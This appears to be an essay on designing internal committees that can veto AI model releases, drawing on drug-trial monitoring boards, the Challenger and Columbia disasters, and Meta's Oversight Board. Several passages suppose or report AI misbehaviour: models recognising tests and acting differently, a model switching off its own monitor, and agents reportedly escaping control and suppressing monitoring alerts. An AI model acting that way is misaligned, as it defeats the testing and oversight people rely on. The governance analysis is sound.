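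On Thursday 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments for heart disease in decades. The committee met the next day and found 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the other group, as Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reported. It called that evening to recommend a halt.

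*End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that Pfizer's chief scientist heard the news at 7 a.m. on Saturday. The company's leaders were on a conference call by eight and decided to stop the trial less than three hours later. That afternoon they began telling hospitals on three continents. They informed the regulator at four, according to Patient Care, and shortly after nine they announced that they were abandoning the drug altogether. Pfizer lost the nearly $1 billion it had invested and the prospect of several billion dollars a year in sales.

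Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, reported that the drug raised HDL, the one measure everyone had expected to matter, by 72% after a year, but that the risk of death was 58% higher. The uncertainty range for that increase in risk was 14% to 119%, and they couldn't explain the deaths. A gap of 31 deaths would not have crossed the boundary in the example above, so patients would have gone on taking the drug if the committee had required as much proof of harm as that boundary requires of benefit.

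### Why sponsors obey advice

The committee could not order Pfizer to do any of this. Such committees almost always just advise the sponsor, which makes the decision. The 2024 draft keeps that division, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024). A data monitoring committee is therefore not strictly a veto body. Sponsors nearly always accept a recommendation to stop for safety, although refusals are hard to count because the committees meet in private.

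One reason is that a sponsor would find it hard to hide a refusal. When a committee reports serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must investigate, and if it concludes that the drug is responsible, it must tell the regulator and the doctors running the trial. Those doctors report to ethics committees, which can withdraw their approval. In some trials, such as the cancer trial described in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, the organisers must also notify the ethics committee whenever they depart from the monitoring committee's advice.

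A sponsor would also gain little by refusing to stop a trial. Pfizer needed the regulator's approval to sell torcetrapib, which it was never going to get for a heart drug that increased deaths. Continuing would have cost more money and exposed the company to lawsuits from patients it had knowingly endangered. Sponsors have also usually accepted the stopping plan in advance, before anyone knew whether it would work against them. Researchers treat interference with these committees as disgraceful. Drazen and Wood (2010), in *Don't Mess with the DSMB* (short for "data and safety monitoring board", another name for such a committee), call it "very bad, even self-destructive" behaviour.

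Public sponsors have sometimes behaved worse than companies. Ellenberg describes how officials of the US heart institute sat in on the confidential sessions of the committee for the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large trials that included hormone therapy. The officials refused to let members meet without them and at times pressed members over what to recommend. Many outside experts depend on the same government for research grants, so they had reason not to keep asking to meet alone. The institute later changed its rules to allow private sessions.

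The Women's Health Initiative also produced a disputed halt. In February 2004 the National Institutes of Health ended its trial of oestrogen alone about a year early, mainly because of extra strokes, although the monitoring committee had not agreed on whether to stop. Early evidence that the treatment might reduce breast cancer fell just short of the usual standard, and it took years of further follow-up to strengthen it. The decision was defensible, since the women were mostly healthy and the strokes were real, but another year of treatment might have helped to show whether oestrogen reduced breast cancer.

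Most arguments about stopping trials early concern trials with promising results. Victor Montori, a critic of early stopping, told I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009) that researchers and sponsors who will profit from a positive finding push to publish it immediately. Critics add that trials stopped early exaggerate a drug's benefits. Defenders reply that the bias is small and correctable, and that it is wrong to withhold a life-saving treatment to get a more precise estimate. Ellenberg thinks a committee that distrusts early results should ask for a stricter stopping boundary at the start, not ignore the one it agreed to. The same temptation at an AI developer would be to stop safety testing as soon as the results are good enough to launch.

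### The night before Challenger

In 1986, NASA had a formal launch review with several levels, but engineers' objections to launching the space shuttle Challenger did not reach the top. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued by telephone against launching the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to work. The company recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch.

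NASA's managers criticized the evidence, which was incomplete because rings had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's team left the call to confer. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation against their own engineers' advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

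The Rogers Commission's investigation found that the officials who gave the final approval had not known of the engineers' opposition. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. A stopping boundary is also of little use if the person under pressure to continue can waive it, as happened at NASA. After finding damage to the seals in 1985, a NASA manager formally barred further launches until the problem was resolved, but he then waived the restriction for each flight, including this one.

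The burden of proof at Thiokol also shifted to the engineers in one evening. They had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas normally those who wanted to launch had to prove that it was safe. A clinical sponsor makes the burden of proof clear before the trial begins.

### Columbia and the technical authority

Seven more people died on 1 February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request.

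The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003), as published by Spaceflight Now, called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick, who was writing for FlightGlobal.

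NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent safety" system of 1986, but concluded that NASA's briefings did not match reality. In practice, hardly anyone could use their formal authority to stop a launch.

NASA accepted much of this. An internal review, the Diaz report of 2004, listed the safety and engineering organisations' lack of authority and independence among the problems to fix. By then, according to its plan for returning to flight, NASA had set up an Engineering and Safety Center that could test and analyse problems independently of the programmes. In 2005 it made selected engineers personally responsible for technical standards, under the chief engineer. It soon reorganised this system, giving the authority to the engineering,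 safety and medical departments and letting dissenters appeal up to the head of the agency.

An independent task group judged in 2005 that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next shuttle flight, according to BTW Media. The three unmet recommendations concerned debris and the heat shield, so the one on the technical authority counted as met, but the board had required only a detailed plan for the authority before that flight. The shuttle Discovery made the flight that July and shed a large piece of foam during launch.

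NASA's reform faced a harder test in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared Discovery not ready to fly because more foam might come off. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, but this is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since even a shuttle with a one in fifty chance of disaster would usually return safely. However, he knew what objections he was overruling and had to answer for his decision publicly, whereas the officials who approved Challenger's launch had never heard the objection to it. The reform made it much harder to bypass the engineers, but it did not give them a veto over the administrator.

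### How much of this an AI developer could copy

In a drug trial, researchers count deaths, which are easy to recognise and are the outcome the sponsor wants to prevent. An AI developer can agree on something to count before a release, such as how often a model acts outside its authorised scope in tests. To be 95% confident that this happens less than once in 1,000 runs, the developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. It would also have to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer may run the test four times and release the model after any pass, the chance of a lucky pass rises to 19%.

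These counts are still only proxies for real-world harm, as HDL was for heart disease. A model may behave differently once it has real users, or when it can tell it is being tested. The medical method would work better for everyday harms, because a developer could give the new model to a random half of its users and compare the two groups. That won't work for a catastrophe that one release in a thousand might cause, because there would be nothing to count until the catastrophe happened.

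A safety committee's private access to the data would be harder to reproduce at an AI developer. Pfizer's executives couldn't see that torcetrapib was dangerous because the danger appeared only in a comparison of thousands of patients, which they didn't have. An AI developer's engineers can see a model's failures themselves, and they need to see them to fix them. Outsiders could keep one final set of tests secret and report the results to the safety committee first. That would give the committee some information that management hadn't filtered, which is most of what it lacks, but it could not stop the company from learning about its own model's failures.

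A drug trial's monitoring committee can manage without a veto because the sponsor can't sell the drug without the regulator's approval, and concealing the committee's advice could ruin the sponsor's application. AI developers don't need any American agency's approval to release a model. OpenAI's committee has more formal authority than Pfizer's had, but an executive who bypassed it would not then have to get past a regulator. The attorneys general who negotiated the committee's powers could sue, but probably after the model was already in use. NASA had no outside regulator for shuttle launches either, and how much authority its engineers had in practice depended heavily on who was running the agency.

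Pressure against delay also grows when rivals continue, though it can arise without competition. Challenger's managers felt it over a postponement of hours or days, even though no competitor was about to launch the same mission. Pfizer had competitors, including Roche, which was developing a similar drug. But Roche had to pass its own trials, so Pfizer's halt did not clear the way for another company to sell a dangerous medicine. An official at the regulator told Berenson that Pfizer's finding would make everybody "appropriately cautious" about similar drugs, though it didn't rule them out.

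An AI developer that halts a release can alert other developers to a problem only if it says what went wrong. The day Pfizer halted its trial, it announced that patients taking its drug were dying more often, so every company with a similar drug knew what to look for. OpenAI gave only a very general explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which left its rivals with much less to test for.

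## Design choices and their costs

An AI developer faces much less outside pressure to obey its safety committee than Pfizer did, so more depends on how it sets up its own veto body.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) groups the design choices under five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has. Most of the boards the paper discusses only advise, but someone designing a body with a veto has to answer the same questions. The paper concludes that no single design suits every company, and it leaves open who should oversee the board.

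*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve AI developers and found board-level oversight of risk at only three. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, partly because its framework named no risk committee, though its board now has one.

### What each choice buys

A veto body's scope can be a list of acts or a broad principle. A list such as "every public release above a certain capability level" leaves little to argue about, which makes open conflict less likely. But executives can also see from the list how to bypass the body, for example by keeping a model for internal use. A phrase like "safety and security" would also cover internal tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, but people would dispute its limits. Schuett and colleagues add that, whatever the scope, the company's own testers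 may check less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

If a release has to wait for approval, a slow or divided body can block even repairs to models already in use. If a release goes ahead unless the body objects, executives gain from delaying the body's decision. A hold that expires unless members vote to renew it is a reasonable compromise.

Requiring fewer objections to halt a release catches more hazards but also stops more safe releases. The number required can depend on the length of the hold. A mistaken three-day pause does little damage, so a single member could reasonably be allowed to order one, while a two-month delay should need a majority. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a high quorum can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board that can meet only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency.

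Members who choose their own successors are harder for management to capture, but they may recruit people who think as they do. If they all resign, nobody may have the right to replace them. Schuett and colleagues would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of a decision. This protects dissenters, but also members who do no work.

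Members with secure terms may still hope for a job at the company afterwards. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Tino Cuéllar as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer in November 2026. He appears to be the former judge whom Anthropic had announced as a trustee that January. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced his work as a trustee. A rule barring members from joining the company for two years after they leave would remove the doubt, but it would also put off some good candidates.

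Equity gives members a reason to stay quiet about harm to outsiders, so fixed pay is better. Axon paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or about $15,000 a year for the usual two meetings. That is enough for occasional advice from busy people, but reviewing every major release takes far more time and would require higher pay. A large fee, however, makes members dependent on the company unless it commits to paying them for the whole term.

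A body with its own staff and lawyer relies less on the people it is checking. Its staff will learn about problems more slowly than insiders do, and will repeat some of the company's work. Having its own lawyer also makes a lawsuit more likely, though the Ben & Jerry's directors would have been helped by early advice on their right to sue.

Direct access to test results is a veto body's best protection against being bypassed. Anthropic's trustees had some access in 2025. Under its safety policy then, the company sent them each deployment decision before going ahead, along with the safeguards report and the feedback on it, but this did not give them a vote. Wider access also has drawbacks. More people can leak the results, members can misread raw data, and engineers may write less frankly if they know that directors will read every message.

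Publishing a veto body's decisions lets outsiders notice if the body has been captured and correct its mistakes. It can also show attackers where a model is weak, and it makes private settlements like the early ones at Ben & Jerry's harder to reach. Publishing the reasons for a decision some weeks later, without the dangerous details, keeps most of the benefit.

An override can correct a body's mistakes, but a low threshold for using it also makes members timid. Schuett and colleagues mention the option of letting the company's directors overrule the body if they reach the same majority as it did. A committee that voted four to one could then be overruled only by four-fifths of the directors. But a committee that split three to two would be easier to overrule, and committees are most likely to split when the evidence is unclear and caution may matter most.

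### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has tried two of the stronger options, separate funding and binding decisions, with its Oversight Board. The Board reviews Meta's decisions to leave up or take down content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and can order Meta to reverse them. In September 2026 it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, 2026). Meta then said it would remove the video, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026).

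The Oversight Board's money is held in a Delaware purpose trust, the same legal form as Anthropic's trust. The trust owns a company that runs the Board. Under the trust agreement (2019), last amended in December 2025, Meta can't revoke the trust. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression, so Meta wouldn't recover the money by making the Board unworkable.

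Future funding is much less secure. The trustees may recommend more, but Meta can refuse for any reason. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, citing Platformer, reports that Meta considered abandoning the Board in the spring of 2026. Meta then added $13 million to keep it going through 2028, less than half of what it had promised for a single year.

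Meta also appoints the trustees and names their chair, whose vote breaks ties. It can tell a trustee to resign without giving a reason during the last six months of any term and early in each renewed term. The published agreement gives that early period as "sixtwelve (612) months", apparently because someone changed six to twelve. If twelve is right, Meta can dismiss a trustee at will during 18 of the 36 months in a renewed term. The trustees don't decide cases, but nobody can dismiss a Board member without the trustees' consent. Meta would therefore have to pressure several trustees to get a Board member removed, which protects the Board but doesn't make it fully independent.

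The Board's record looks good at first. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who are both Board members, count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. They say that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part, by the Board's own reckoning.

The Oversight Board's binding decisions mostly concern single posts, and taking down one video costs Meta almost nothing. Recommendations about general rules can cost more, but Meta is free to reject them. When Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened rules on immigration and gender identity in January 2025, the Board could only criticise him afterwards for acting too hastily. Its record is weak evidence about whether a company would obey a binding decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Under the trust agreement, Meta's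 platforms only "intend to follow" the Board's content decisions.

Yoshino and Lemos propose that AI companies create similar bodies. Each would have irrevocable funding and publish reasons for every decision. Its members would come from around the world, serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. The company would have to respond publicly to both orders and advice. The body would judge the company by standards that the company couldn't change for convenience, such as prior commitments or international human rights law. Yoshino and Lemos find that Anthropic's trust falls short of this design, citing its secret agreement, one-year terms and little-understood override. The Oversight Board's open letter *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) addressed the call for independent oversight to people who build AI.

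Their own Board only partly meets the funding condition, but this supports the proposal, since Meta's hesitation in 2026 shows why the condition matters. The harder objection is timing, because the Board usually rules on posts after Meta has decided whether to leave them up or take them down. A body that ruled on models after launch could set useful precedents but might act too late to prevent harm. Human rights law also gives little guidance on how much hacking skill is too much for a model. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept outside boards, and they expect those boards to get information more slowly than internal ones.

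Social Media Today adds that the Board was supposed to show how one independent body could govern every platform, an ambition that seems to have faded. Yoshino and Lemos concede that content moderation differs from AI governance and that their Board is a work in progress. Their advice on money and tenure carries over well to an AI developer, but their advice on deciding cases would need large changes before it could govern a release.

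### Help from outside the company

An internal veto body needs someone outside the company who can impose consequences when executives ignore it. It may also need outsiders to tell it what the executives haven't.

State attorneys general can do the first of these jobs. Those of California and Delaware have authority over changes to OpenAI's nonprofit because the company is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. In September 2025, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025), they wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this. Anthropic has no controlling charity for them to supervise.

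In November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Such claims don't depend on a charity being involved, so the state could bring them against other developers too. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has tested these allegations.

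The suit came four months after the attack, too late to help anyone stop the test. It may help before the next test, because directors who have faced a lawsuit have a stronger reason to ask what the company is testing. In a separate case, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) goes further and names Altman personally as well as the Foundation. An executive who risks personal liability may want the safety committee's approval on record, or he may want less put in writing.

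Whistleblowers and auditors can supply missing information. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for employees who find a safety flaw but fear their managers. California already protects AI whistleblowers, and in November 2026 an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended extending that protection to contractors and former employees.

Auditors are a weaker check when the company chooses them, as it usually does. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so that the work continues. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. This would weaken the pressure, but officials might choose evaluators who don't know the systems well.

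The White House accord of September 2026 deals with how information reaches directors. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each agreed to designate an independent board committee that receives reports from internal teams and outside auditors and ensures that the company fixes any problems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Receiving reports directly from auditors would make the committee less dependent on the chief executive. But the quoted commitments don't include a power to stop a release, and the accord is voluntary. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

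Only some of these measures can be enforced today.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Use to an internal veto body |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two states | Binding on OpenAI | Directors can't quietly withdraw the committee's powers |
| California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | Law | Incidents are harder to hide |
| California's whistleblower protection | Law | Employees can raise concerns with less fear |
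| California's suit against OpenAI | Pending | A court may order changes in how OpenAI tests models |
| Board committee and outside auditor under the White House accord | Voluntary promise | Auditors report to directors |
| Evaluators working inside OpenAI | Voluntary arrangement | The committee could get a second view of the models |
| State emergency shutdown power, 48-hour incident reports, state-assigned auditors | Proposals | Officials could act when a company won't |

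The shutdown power would let California officials order a dangerous system turned off when its developer refuses to contain it. This would fill a gap that most release vetoes leave, since a committee that has approved a model may be unable to agree on withdrawing it. The power could also do harm if an official misjudged the danger or wanted to punish a company, or if hospitals relied on the system. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on the idea.

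### A worked design

Suppose a developer has a chief executive and eight outside directors on its board, and wants a separate five-member committee that can veto releases. The following rules would suit this developer fairly well.

| Choice | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Releases and high-risk internal tests of any model above a set capability level; urgent security fixes are exempt | Disputes about the level |
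| Default outcome | Nothing goes ahead without a code that the committee's staff hold | A slow committee delays safe models |
| Objections | One member can pause a model for 3 days, once; two can hold it for 30 days; three can add 60 days at a time | More needless holds |
| Appointment and removal | Directors choose from an outside panel's shortlist, and the panel chooses if they take more than 60 days; one six-year term; removal only for misconduct | Weak members stay |
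| Pay | $200,000 a year, no equity, and no job at the developer for two years afterwards | Fewer candidates |
| Staff and counsel | Ten staff and a lawyer, with three years' money in advance and a contractual right to sue | Duplicated work and more lawsuits |
| Test results | Test logs and outside evaluators' reports reach the committee and the executives together | Leaks |
| Publication | Reasons within 30 days, without dangerous details | Less room for quiet compromise |
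| Override | Seven of the eight outside directors, after the first 30 days, with published reasons and a further 14-day wait | A mistaken hold can last |

If each of the eleven employees costs $400,000 a year, the committee needs about $5.4 million annually, or $16 million in advance. The annual amount is less than a fifth of what Meta promised its Board each year from 2024, though the outside evaluators would cost extra. Under the assumptions in the earlier voting example, letting any two of five members block a release would stop 91% of hazardous releases and 8% of safe ones.

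Suppose a developer has agreed in advance that a model may act outside its authorised scope in no more than one run in 1,000, and a new model does so four times in 2,000 runs. Engineers retrain it, and it then passes 3,000 runs without a failure. Two committee members still object, because the model may have learned to recognise the tests. They hold the release for 30 days while outside evaluators try tests the developer has never seen. If each day of delay costs $5 million, the hold costs $150 million.

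If the new tests reveal more failures, a third member will probably join the two objectors and extend the hold. If not, the two can't extend it alone, so the staff must release the code and the committee publishes the dissent. The objectors may still be right about the model, but the executives knew from the start when the dispute would end and what evidence might change the result.

A chief executive who hides test results is harder to deal with. Suppose a model switches off its own monitor in an internal test, and he tells staff to leave this out of their report. The committee might still find out from the logs, the outside evaluators or an employee who contacts the committee's lawyer. If each route works half the time and they are independent, all three fail only one time in eight. But he could block several of these routes at once by having a small loyal team run the test on a separate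 system. The logs can also fail even if he does not interfere. California noted in its complaint that OpenAI's internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

If the committee finds out, two members can hold the model at once and send the evidence to the outside directors, who can dismiss him. Leaving dismissal to the directors lets the committee deal with the model without first deciding whether he should go. But directors under his influence may keep him. The committee could then publish what he did and go to court.

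He might also order engineers or AI systems to rebuild the release software so it no longer requires the code. By then only a court, a cloud provider or the state could stop him. If he had already let outsiders download the model, nobody could recover every copy.

The committee can also be wrong. Suppose it believes that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, because its advisers missed that the instructions don't work. Meanwhile, customers keep using an older model with a flaw that lets criminals steal their data. Three members extend the hold. Outside biologists can read the members' published reasons and point out the mistake, and the members may change their minds. If they don't, seven outside directors can overrule them, and the model can go out 44 days after the hold began. The 14-day wait gives an attorney general time to ask a court to intervene.

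The directors may be mistaken too. If 25 of every 100 extended holds are mistaken, and the directors overrule 80% of the mistaken holds and 20% of the justified ones, they free 20 safe models and 15 dangerous ones. This does more good than harm only if a dangerous release is less than a third worse than a needless hold. With a higher threshold for overruling, they might overrule 40% of the mistaken holds and 2% of the justified ones, freeing 10 safe models and 1.5 dangerous ones on average. This does more good than harm if a dangerous release is less than about seven times as bad as a needless hold.

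For a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, seven times is far too low. The developer could reasonably remove the override for such dangers. Without the override, if the committee was wrong about the pathogen and wouldn't admit it, customers would be stuck with the flawed older model until enough members' terms ended.
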